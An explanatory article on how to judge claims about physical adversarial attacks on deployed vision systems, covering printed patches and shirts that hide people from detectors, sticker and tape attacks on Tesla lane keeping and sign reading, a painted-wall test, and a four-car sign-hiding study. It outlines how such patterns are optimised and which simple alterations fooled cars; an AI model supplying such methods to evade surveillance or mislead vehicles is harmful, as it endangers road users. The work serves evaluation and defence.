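# Evaluating adversarial attacks on deployed systems: representative trials and claims of real-world performance

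## What an adversarial attack on a deployed system is

An adversarial attack is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning system err. It may be an image file with a few altered pixels, a sticker on a road sign, a printed spectacle frame or a patterned shirt. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the academic study of such attacks on neural networks to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others, who found that minor changes to an image could cause large, unexpected changes in a vision model's output.

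A deployed system is a complete product or service in use, including its machine-learning model and everything around it. In a security camera, the parts around the model include the lens and sensor, the video compression, the software that follows a person from frame to frame, and the rules for alerting a guard. Evtimov and colleagues, drawing on their work on products with millions of users, point out that most published studies attack a single model in isolation.

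A deployed product includes much more than its model, as a printed patch that hides a person from a camera shows. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made such a patch, about 40 centimetres square, for a person to hold in front of the body. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists it as the first physical attack on person detection.

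### Making the pattern

The target was YOLOv2, an openly available detector, meaning a model that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and outputs five candidate boxes for every cell. Each box has an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as "person". An image 416 pixels square gives a 13 by 13 grid, and so 845 candidates. An attack meant to hide a person fails if even one of these boxes still detects them. For this reason Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, consider detectors much harder to defeat than classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image.

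Thys and colleagues started from random pixels and improved them in a loop. They ran YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians to locate the people, pasted the current patch onto each person at a fixed place in the box, and ran the detector again. Then they worked out how each pixel of the patch should change to lower a total loss,

L = α·L(print) + β·L(smooth) + L(object),

and repeated the process, leaving the detector itself unchanged. L(print) adds up how far each pixel lies from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L(smooth) grows with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. L(object) is the highest objectness score left in the image, and the team set the weights α and β by trial. Before each pasting they also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise, so that the pattern would have some chance of surviving a real camera.

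An attack can weaken when it is used against a model trained on different data. When the team tried to lower the objectness and "person" scores together, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. This patch should do worse against a model whose training data contained no teddy bears.

The whole procedure needs white-box access, meaning the attacker must be able to see inside the target model and calculate with it. Someone facing a commercial camera usually can't do this and has only black-box access. Attackers commonly get round this with a transfer attack, building the pattern on a stand-in, or "surrogate", model and then using it on the target. These patterns often transfer poorly. Thys and colleagues report that their patches do not carry over well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors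 in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the loss in simulation for its own printed pattern, which had 61% and 74% success against the two detectors it was optimised for, and 10% to 13% when the detectors were swapped.

Assumptions of this kind belong in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) gives a clear example. The attacker wants to evade the person detector in a surveillance system and has complete knowledge of one detector while making the patch. The patch should then work on detectors the attacker has never examined. The number of attempts also matters, because a person walking past a shop camera may get only one, and Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of every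 component.

### Testing it on stored images

In a digital test, the experimenter inserts the attack into stored images or data. Thys and colleagues pasted their patches into test photographs from the Inria pedestrian dataset and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found. Recall without a patch was 100% because the team used YOLOv2's own detections as the right answers, so the test doesn't measure how often YOLOv2 misses unpatched people in those photographs. The best patch reduced recall to 26%. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for a little of the loss.

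Digital tests take little effort and are exactly repeatable, so they are good for comparing one pattern with another, but they leave out the effects of the printer, the cloth and the camera. Placement mattered even in these tests. Thys and colleagues noted that where the patch failed to hide someone, it was away from the centre of the body.

### Printing, wearing and filming it

In a physical test, the attack is an object that reaches the system through its sensors. Thys and colleagues printed their patch and filmed people holding it. They reported that it "seems to work quite well" and that holding it in the correct position seemed quite important, but they gave no count.

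A shirt folds in ways that a piece of cardboard held straight does not. Xu and colleagues ran the earlier team's code on their own footage, printed the result on a T-shirt, and found that it hid a moving wearer from YOLOv2 in 18% of video frames. Their own pattern, which they optimised with a mathematical model of how fabric bends, reached 57%, compared with 74% in simulation. Success varied with posture (32% for a sitting wearer) and camera position. It dropped sharply at 30 degrees from head-on, and beyond about 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, warn of "catastrophic drops" for earlier printed patches when the viewing angle changes.

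The camera also weakens the pattern. To isolate this effect, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, dressed these "paper dolls" in flat paper patches and photographed them again. Although most of the dolls had no folds and none moved like a walking person, the patches did only slightly better than on full-size posters and clearly worse than in simulation. The team inferred that most of the drop in effectiveness from simulation to the physical world comes from the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. The inference is indirect, but if it is right, a result obtained with a phone is weak evidence about a security camera with different optics and compression. The system's software may also squash each frame into a square before detection, which *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* names as a cause of much weaker patches.

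The percentages above are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the experimenters counted as successful. What counts as an attempt differs from paper to paper, so a rate is hard to use without its definition. Xu and colleagues treated each video frame as an attempt, and in their simulations a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes. Wu and colleagues counted photographs, and they recorded a separate "partial success" when the detector's box covered less than half the person. Their best shirts reached roughly 50% on YOLOv2.

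### Meeting the product

Suppose someone wears the shirt into a shop. The shop's surveillance system may use a detector that has nothing in common with YOLOv2. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, describe what happens after detection: software links detections across frames, attaches an identity to each track and may then trigger recording or an alert. Many low-light installations also combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and a test in visible light gives little information about those systems.

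Two kinds of success therefore need separate names. Model-level success means that the model gives a wrong output, for example on a single video frame. System-level success means that the whole product does what the attacker wanted. In the shop, that would mean raising no alert while the wearer is inside. Thys and colleagues treated model-level success as system-level success when they presented their recall figures as a measure of alarms circumvented, although their test contained no alarm system.

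An attack's success rate per frame can be much higher than its success rate over a whole clip. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, printed a shirt, trousers and hat and filmed people walking in them. Across 200 clips, YOLOv3, a later version of the same detector, missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames on average, but it missed them in every frame in only 39.6% of clips. The second figure can't be calculated from the first. If frames failed independently at 86.2%, the chance of staying hidden for even 30 frames, about a second of video, would be near 1%, so the misses evidently come in long runs. Neither figure is a system-level success rate, because that also depends on the system's alarm rule, which the experiment did not include. A product that alerts on a single detection would catch the wearer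 in about 60% of such clips, whereas one that requires several seconds of continuous detection would catch far fewer.

Other parts of a product can make an attack less effective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with 30 types of patch, photographed at three distances and under five light levels. The printed patch defeated an undefended detector, but two of the filters placed in front of the detector effectively removed the patch. Physical attacks also tend to succeed in one frame and fail in the next, and Evtimov and colleagues suggest using that inconsistency as a warning sign.

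A product is not always a harder target than a single model, though. In the systems they examined, Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. Testing a single model cannot expose this weakness. In driving, the relevant outcome also depends on what happens after detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls for tests that include tracking, planning and control, and that measure results such as collision rates.

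### What papers call "real-world"

Authors attach the phrase "real-world" to quite different amounts of evidence. Five levels cover most of what a reader will meet.

| Level of evidence | What the tester does | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Inserts the pattern into photographs or simulated video | Printing, fabric, the camera, the rest of the product |
| Filmed object, open model | Prints the pattern, films it and runs the footage through a public model | The product's own camera, model, tracking and alarm rules |
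| One commercial product | Puts the object in front of a complete product | Other products, and other versions or settings of this one |
| A sample of products | Repeats the test on several products chosen to stand for a market | Conditions, people and attackers outside the test; later updates |
| Sustained use | Follows the attack through weeks or months of ordinary use | Places, people and products outside the trial |

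The wording of a claim is a poor guide to its level. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports an attack on four pedestrian-tracking programs in a simulated traffic intersection, viewed from a virtual camera 4.5 metres up. The attack was weaker against one of them, QdTrack, which partly made up for missed detections using information from other moments in the video. The paper claims that such detection failures translate directly to "system-level disruption in real-world infrastructure surveillance scenarios", but its experiment belongs in the first row of the table.

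Most of the clothing and patch literature sits in the second row. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes printed patches as "effectively rendering persons invisible to detection systems in real-world physical environments", based on tests against object detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) is an example of useful work at this level. It filmed from a moving car as it approached a person holding either a patch or a blank sheet. The detector reliably found the person with the blank sheet. With the patch, one detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for more than two continuous seconds once the car was within 4 metres. The blank sheet rules out the possibility that any piece of paper would have had the same effect. The test included no braking system, so it does not show whether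 a car would have braked.

Some tests fall between rows of the table. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* showed its patches on a flat screen to keep every trial alike, a sensible choice that tests a real camera but not cloth. Later writers can also move a result up the table by accident. Dela Cruz and colleagues credit Thys and colleagues with having established attacks "directly against automated surveillance cameras", but Thys and colleagues ran their 2019 footage through YOLOv2, not a surveillance product.

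Tests on commercial products are much rarer. For road signs, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models, whereas earlier commercial tests each covered one. None of the person-hiding experiments described above reaches the third row, let alone the fifth, which involves shirts fading in the wash and manufacturers updating their software.

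Dela Cruz and colleagues propose their own ladder of five stages: digital tests, short-range physical tests, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. They judge that far fewer papers cover all five stages than cover the early ones. The conditions get harder with each stage, but no stage requires a commercial product, so the ladder complements the table.

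A higher row does not guarantee a lower or less misleading number. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports 86.56% success in digital tests and, in physical tests, "up to" 100% for a wearer standing still and 77% for one in motion. "Up to" marks a best case, and a best case in the second row can easily exceed an average in the first.

### What a result carries over to

Any test covers only a few systems, conditions, people and attack methods, but readers usually want to know about many more. The results apply to those others only to the extent that the tested ones represent them. In a representative trial, the experimenters choose systems, conditions and people that represent those the claim covers.

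A large sample of one factor does not make up for a small sample of another. Wu and colleagues collected 360 photographs of one person at ten locations for their shirt experiment. The ten locations give some evidence about the effects of background and light. But the experiment has only one wearer, and a thousand more photographs of that person would not show whether the shirts work for someone taller or heavier. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues found small samples throughout the tests on people that they reviewed.

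Xu and colleagues filmed some videos with people and places absent from their training footage. In these videos, their adversarial shirt had a 59% success rate against YOLOv2, close to the overall 57%. This is evidence that the shirt's effect extends to new wearers and new places when filmed with an iPhone X and processed by YOLOv2. The result doesn't show whether the shirt would work against a different detector, and their transfer figures suggest that it would do badly.

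Attackers also differ in what they know and how well they can prepare. In a study, the person wearing an adversarial pattern often works with the people who made it and knows which camera is filming. Someone who bought a shirt with the pattern online has neither advantage. A determined intruder who owns the same model of camera and can rehearse at home might do better than the wearer in the study.

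The same limits apply to failures. The older patch's 18% success rate on a T-shirt did not show that printed shirts were a minor threat to YOLOv2, since the pattern that Xu and colleagues later designed for cloth did three times as well. Knowing the mechanism can help extend a result slightly beyond the conditions tested. If a pattern stops working at 7 metres because the camera no longer resolves it, a sharper camera will probably extend the range, but that is a prediction until someone films it.

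## Choosing between a demonstration and a representative trial

A tester first has to decide whether the test should show that an attack can work (an existence claim), that it works a certain share of the time in stated conditions (a rate claim), or that it works better than another attack or better against one product than against another (a comparison claim). One well-documented success proves an existence claim but provides almost no evidence for a rate or comparison claim.

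An exploratory demonstration is a small test that shows something can happen but does not estimate how often. It costs much less than a representative trial and is enough for some purposes.

### The evidence each claim needs

Suppose a tester sticks tape on a speed-limit sign and a passing car then displays the wrong limit. To support an existence claim, the tester should record the car, its hardware and software versions, the exact alteration and the outcome, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run. The tester should also run a control in which the same car passes the same sign without tape. If the car misreads that sign too, the tape may have had no effect. For a wall painted to look like a road, the control is a plain wall of the same material.

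A claim about an attack's success rate needs a count of every attempt, including the failures, and a rule for what counts as a success. The attempts must also cover the conditions that the claim is about. One success in one attempt is consistent with almost any success rate. If ten teams each try an attack once, and it works 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one team films a success, and viewers of the film may never hear about the other teams.

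To support a comparison, the tester has to measure both rates in the same way and change only the thing being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attacks on AI systems do not meet this standard.

Three well-known demonstrations on Tesla cars used a complete commercial product, which makes them much more realistic than most of the clothing and patch studies. However, none of their main published accounts gives a usable success rate.

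### Keen Lab and the false lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes work on one car, a Tesla Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the driver-assistance hardware and software version 2018.6.1. The team carried out adversarial attacks on the car's automatic wipers and lane keeping. They also steered the car remotely with a gamepad, but that was not an adversarial attack because they did it by breaking into the car's computer.

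The wiper software scores the likelihood of water on the windscreen from 0 to 1. The team could feed images into the car's computer and read the score, but they treated the network that produced it as a black box. They began with 50 random noise patterns and had the car score an image with each pattern added. They then moved each pattern towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version in the group, and repeated the process. The score for one dry image rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started.

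That test was digital. Nobody can alter every pixel a camera records on a real road, so the team showed patterns on a television and used the car's own scores to improve them. Fine black and white speckles hardly raised the score, and the team suspected the camera could not resolve them. A coarser pattern, with a texture like stone or water, had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

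For lane keeping, the team first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around the line removed the left lane from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. They judged the lane recognition robust against this kind of attack. They then tried adding a false lane. Three tiny squares in a camera image were enough for the software to detect a lane with high confidence. When the team stuck small markers on the ground at an intersection, the car, steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane.

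Tencent Keen Security Lab does not report how many runs it made or how many failed, so its result shows only that the attack can work on that car, with that software, at that intersection and in ordinary weather.

In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla did not dispute what the car had done. It called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should be ready to do so. That argument depends on a different rate, how often a driver would react in time, and neither side gave figures for it. Tesla also objected that drivers would not encounter a television placed directly in front of the windscreen, as in the wiper test. The team had suggested that an attacker could put a screen at the roadside or in the back window of a taxi, but a test with a television close to the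 car does not show whether either would work.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. His company was less complimentary. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla praised the skill involved but said that the report did not qualify for its reward scheme for security flaws. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also said the sticker attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

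Tesla mentioned no change to lane keeping in its published reply. Someone would have to repeat the test on current software before applying the result to a current car.

### McAfee and the speed-limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of research by the security company McAfee on cars that read road signs. "ADAS" stands for advanced driver assistance systems. The team first designed stickers that made their own webcam-connected sign classifier misread a sign. They then tried the stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both used the EyeQ3 camera system from the supplier Mobileye.

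The stickers caused the Model X to display a 35 mph limit as 85. The team then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop. They went from four stickers to one piece of black tape, about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the "3", and the car still displayed 85.

Getting the dashboard to show the wrong speed limit is a model-level success. To find out whether the error would change how the car drove, the team read owners' forums and Tesla's software notes, and learned that cruise control could set its speed from the detected limit. When they tried this with the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. The effect seemed to occur only the first time the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever.

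McAfee writes that if the camera misreads the sign, the feature engages "100% of the time". The overall rate also depends on how often the camera misreads the sign and how often a driver double-taps the lever at the right moment. For the misreading, McAfee reports "a high rate of reproducibility" and refers readers to a separate document for the number of tests. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars had sped up by 50 miles per hour, which is more than McAfee's account of the braking supports.

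McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye more than four months before publication. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Tesla said it would not correct the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Beene (2020) reports in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving.

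A tester could check Mobileye's claim about human drivers by showing the sign briefly to a group of drivers and asking them what the limit was. The McAfee team say that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but this does not show whether those people read 35 and missed the tape or read 85.

McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera. The camera did not appear to misread the sign, though McAfee called this testing "very limited". New Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras by then and did not appear to read speed signs at all. But Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, told MIT Technology Review that a sizable number of the older cars were still on the road and that their owners could not upgrade to the newer hardware.

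### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, tested whether a Tesla would drive into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reports that his Model Y, on Autopilot at 40 mph, went through the Styrofoam without stopping. For comparison, Rober used a Lexus fitted with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. InsideEVs reported that the lidar company Luminar supplied the Lexus.

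Rober designed the wall to make the car's software err, which makes it an adversarial attack even though it required no access to Tesla's software and no calculation.

According to Futurism, Tesla enthusiasts objected that Autopilot was no longer on when the car hit the wall, and that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, the more advanced system Tesla sells separately. Sportskeeda reported that Rober then released raw footage and said Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the impact, although his feet were not touching the pedals. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, 17 frames last a little over half a second. A car at 40 mph covers about 10 metres in that time and needs roughly 20 metres to stop under hard braking. If the footage ran at about that rate, Autopilot had already failed to brake in time before it disengaged.

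The objection about Full Self-Driving is stronger, because a result on Autopilot does not show how a different system would perform. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, therefore repeated the test with Full Self-Driving, first using a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's third-generation computer and software version 12.5.4.2. The car failed to detect the wall on several runs, and InsideEVs reported that Paul had to brake every time. He had propped the wall against a truck, so a collision would have destroyed the car.

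Paul's test therefore ended differently from Rober's. Rober let the car hit the wall, whereas Paul observed that the car had not slowed by the time he braked and that its display did not show the wall. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) quotes him as having "No doubt" that the Model Y would have gone through. He was probably right, but a run that ends when the driver brakes can't rule out that the car would have braked very late.

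Paul then borrowed a 2025 Cybertruck with the fourth-generation computer and software version 13.2.8. It stopped by itself in both of the runs that MotorBiscuit describes. The vehicle, the computer, the software and the light had all changed, since the Cybertruck runs took place in the evening, in front of a picture coloured for daylight. Any of these differences might explain the result, so it doesn't show that the newer system solved the problem. Two runs are also very few. A vehicle that failed to stop half the time would still stop twice in a row in one test out of four.

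Carscoops noted that some viewers wanted Paul to also test with a mannequin and in rain. Those tests would have covered other hazards. To find out why the Cybertruck stopped, he would have needed to test the two vehicles alternately in the same light and, if possible, run old and new software on the same vehicle.

### What demonstrations are good for

A single success refutes the claim that something cannot happen. McAfee's test showed that two inches of tape on a sign could cause an error of 50 mph in one camera's reading. Before the test, a manufacturer might have assumed that a sign had to look badly damaged to cause an error that large. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has traditionally provided this kind of existence proof.

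The refutation is easy to take too far, though. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* draws the lesson from McAfee's work that all computer vision systems can potentially be fooled. This may well be true, and many other experiments support it, but a test of one camera is only a small part of the evidence.

Demonstrations can also uncover failures that nobody was looking for. Trials are badly suited to this because they have to specify the attack and the measure of success beforehand. Keen Lab thought of adding a false lane only after struggling to erase a real one. In *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, the security writer Schneier quotes the abstract of a study in which researchers made a Tesla stop suddenly by showing phantom road signs for a few milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. A tester who had planned only for stickers and tape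 would not have included this attack.

The evidence that demonstrations prompt repairs is mixed. In earlier work, Keen Lab broke into Tesla's driver-assistance computer remotely, and it reports that Tesla fixed the flaw after Keen Lab disclosed it. That flaw was in ordinary program code, which a company can correct with an update. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a repair to existing systems for the stickers or the tape. Mobileye's newer camera apparently read the altered sign correctly, but Mobileye may well have improved it for other reasons.

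A cheap demonstration can help a team decide whether an expensive trial is worthwhile. Keen Lab's attempt to erase a lane needed conspicuous patches, so there was little reason to spend months measuring its success rate. When a demonstration succeeds, the next step can be fairly modest. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone with a portable projector to show false traffic signs to a car fitted with a Mobileye product. They tested how the signs' colour, shape and diameter, the projection speed and the surrounding light affected the attack. Such tests begin to map the operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which the attack works, and show which conditions a trial must cover.

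### The comparison with medicine

Medical researchers also distinguish exploratory studies from confirmatory ones. In an exploratory study, they are looking for something worth testing, so they may adjust the dose, the measurements or the choice of patients as they learn. In a confirmatory study, they fix the treatment, the main outcome and the number of patients in advance. Effects that look promising in exploratory studies often turn out smaller in confirmatory ones, partly because researchers selected them for looking promising.

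Keen Lab and McAfee worked by exploration, changing their patterns, dropping what failed and keeping what worked. This is a sensible way to find an attack, but the successes it produces do not give an unbiased success rate. To measure one, McAfee would have had to fix the size and position of the tape and then count successes over new runs, ideally with cars and signs not used in the design.

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, so the claim that the treatment is better for other patients is an inference.

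However, the comparison fails in several places, most importantly because an attacker may need only one success and can choose the moment. An average over patients is useful to a doctor, who has to treat whoever arrives, but someone attacking a car's vision system can wait for dusk, pick the intersection where the attack works best and try again the next day. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. A success rate too low for a new drug can therefore be a serious security problem. A piece of tape left on a sign can also affect many cars without further effort from the attacker.

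This argument has limits. Repeated attempts are often not independent, since a camera that reads a particular sign correctly today will probably do so tomorrow. Attempts can also be risky for the attacker if someone is watching.

A person who wants to hide from cameras needs to succeed every time. If a shirt defeats a camera 95% of the time, someone who walks past twenty cameras has only a 36% chance of avoiding all of them, assuming the outcomes are independent. A demonstration that the shirt can defeat a camera is therefore of very little use to this person.

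A single case is stronger evidence in a well-controlled attack test than in medicine. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. If a camera repeatedly reads a plain sign correctly but misreads the same sign with tape on it, coincidence is a much less likely explanation. Without the control runs, the misreading is little more than an anecdote.

### The objection that demonstrations mislead

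Albert and colleagues argue that adversarial research without representative trials can cause real harm, and that researchers often carry out physical tests "as an afterthought or demonstration". They are concerned about what happens after publication. Advocates who wanted to use adversarial techniques in high-risk situations had approached several of them. Someone in that position may take a demonstration that a technique can work as evidence that it will work for them.

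The reply to this objection is that requiring full trials would suppress useful warnings. McAfee's team spent 18 months on their research and depended on colleagues who owned the right cars. Mobileye cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles, of many makes and ages. If the team had needed a representative sample before publishing, they would probably have published much later or not at all, and the weakness would have remained. Outside researchers rarely have a fleet of vehicles or the maker's records. The manufacturer can usually find out far more easily how widespread a problem is, but it needs a reason to investigate.

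Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of a result. A manufacturer that investigates a rare fault loses some engineering time, whereas the police may identify a protester who trusts a shirt that rarely works. A demonstration is therefore enough to justify warning the manufacturer, but it is a poor basis for relying on the attack. The objection to demonstrations is also limited in scope. Albert and colleagues reviewed hats, clothing and glasses but left out attacks on stop signs, and they conclude that researchers who wish to make claims about "real world" attacks need actual real-world testing.

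A warning can still cause needless alarm. Rober's video had more than 20 million views within days, and few of those viewers were engineers deciding what to investigate. Povolny told MIT Technology Review that McAfee wanted to raise awareness and was "not trying to spread fear". McAfee's post is fairly careful about this. It names the affected hardware, describes the lever condition and calls the work "highly academic at this time".

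Even when a full trial costs too much, researchers should report the information they already have. A team that drives a car over stickers can publish the number of runs, the failures, and the changes it made between runs. Keen Lab could have done this without any further testing. Albert and colleagues also want publishers to require researchers to state the limits of their tests in the introduction and conclusion as well as in the methods, which would take almost no extra work.

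### When a demonstration should lead to a trial

A representative trial is necessary when a decision depends on how often an attack works. The clearest case is when people will rely on the attack for protection. A company that sells an adversarial shirt, or an organisation that recommends one to people at risk, needs to know how often the shirt fails and for whom. Regulators and manufacturers similarly need to know how often an attack succeeds when they choose between a recall, a software change and no action.

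The case for a representative trial is stronger when many vulnerable products will stay in use. The older Teslas could not take the newer hardware, so the weakness was likely to last as long as the cars did. When a maker can fix the fault quickly, fixing it and testing the fix is usually better than precisely measuring the attack's success rate before the fix.

A trial is also worthwhile when researchers and a manufacturer disagree about something it can measure. Tesla's reply to Keen Lab, for example, depends on whether drivers correct the steering in time, which researchers could study in a simulator or on a closed track. When a manufacturer says that a newer version has solved the problem, the trial should include an attempt to adapt the attack. One failed attack on the new version shows little, because the attacker may only need to adjust the pattern.

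Before anyone pays for a trial, the effect should be reproduced with the attack fixed in advance, preferably by someone who did not design it. Paul's Model Y runs nearly meet this standard for the painted wall, although he changed the driving system and the endpoint. An attack that needs conspicuous materials or an unlikely sequence of driver actions should have lower priority, unless the harm would be severe.

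The people who find an attack do not have to run the representative trial themselves. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that McAfee's findings showed why autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test", and safety advocates had asked US regulators and lawmakers to require one. A standard test would make manufacturers measure how often their own products fail, and outside researchers could continue to publish small demonstrations.

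## Testing the whole product instead of a stand-in model

The "vision test" for cars that Cummings proposed would have to run on complete cars, since a product can be harder or easier to fool than a publicly available detector. In a car, a radar sensor or an alert driver may also compensate for the camera's mistake.

Researchers have rarely tested complete cars. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 attacks and marks 15 as tested in the real world, a label that includes stationary tests in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues found six studies that had used printed patches or posters in physical tests to hide a sign or make a false one appear. Only two of the six had tested their attacks on a commercial car.

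### Four cars on a rooftop

For a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so they call them C1 to C4 and say that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Each attack was meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The threat model gave the attacker no access to the cars' software, so Wang and colleagues ran transfer attacks. They chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these had already hidden signs from models other than the ones used to design them. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from those teams, and repeated the original tests. Their versions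 of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and their SIB did better (84.5% against 60.5%). Without this check, an attack's failure on a car could have been due to a poor reproduction.

The researchers built every attack on two stand-in models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which represent the two main designs of detector. Two signs, three attacks and two stand-in models make 12 printed patterns. Only one of the cars displays both kinds of sign, so there are five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with every attack and stand-in model makes 30 combinations.

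The team worked on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They started each run about 50 metres from the sign, which was farther than the car could read a plain one, and drove past at the speed limit there, 5 mph. They ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign. This is system-level success, at least for a driver who relies on the display. As a control, the team drove past plain signs, and the cars displayed all of them correctly.

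| Car | Signs it displays | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop, speed limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The two successes were RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, both of which hid the stop sign from C2.

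The published transfer rates poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one of its patterns fooled C2 every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its designers had used it to fool a commercial vehicle of an unnamed model, but it failed against all four cars here.

The 6.67% is an average over combinations, and no particular attacker has that chance of success. An attacker who knew which pattern worked on C2's stop-sign display would have succeeded in every run, while one targeting C3 would have failed with all six patterns.

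### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues propose that many of the attacks failed because the cars store signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a plain sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory every time, even after a minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, whereas these three cars seemed to store the sign's type and position until they had passed it, which the team calls spatial memorization.

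For a car with such a memory, one clear view of the sign is enough. Suppose the car can read a plain sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to see the sign for a time t to store it. In that time it covers a distance v·t, so the approach contains m = d/(v·t) stretches, and the car could store the sign in any one of them. To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. If the stretches are independent and the chance of success in each is x, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

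P(hide) = x^m.

An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails in every stretch, which has probability (1 − x)^m, so

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 0.5^5 = 3.1% of the time, and the false-sign attack succeeds 96.9% of the time. A tester who averaged over video frames would have reported a 50% success rate for both.

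In practice, the chance of success varies with distance, and researchers measure it over segments of whatever length is convenient. If they have measured rates f1 to fn in n equal segments, the team's formulas become

SysHA = (f1 · f2 · … · fn)^(m/n)

for hiding attacks, and

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f1) · (1 − f2) · … · (1 − fn)]^(m/n)

for false signs. The exponent adjusts for the difference between the number of segments measured and the number of chances the car has to store the sign.

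The team printed stop signs bearing each attack, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and ran the footage through the open models the attacks were designed for. They then applied the hiding formula, averaging over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memory times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

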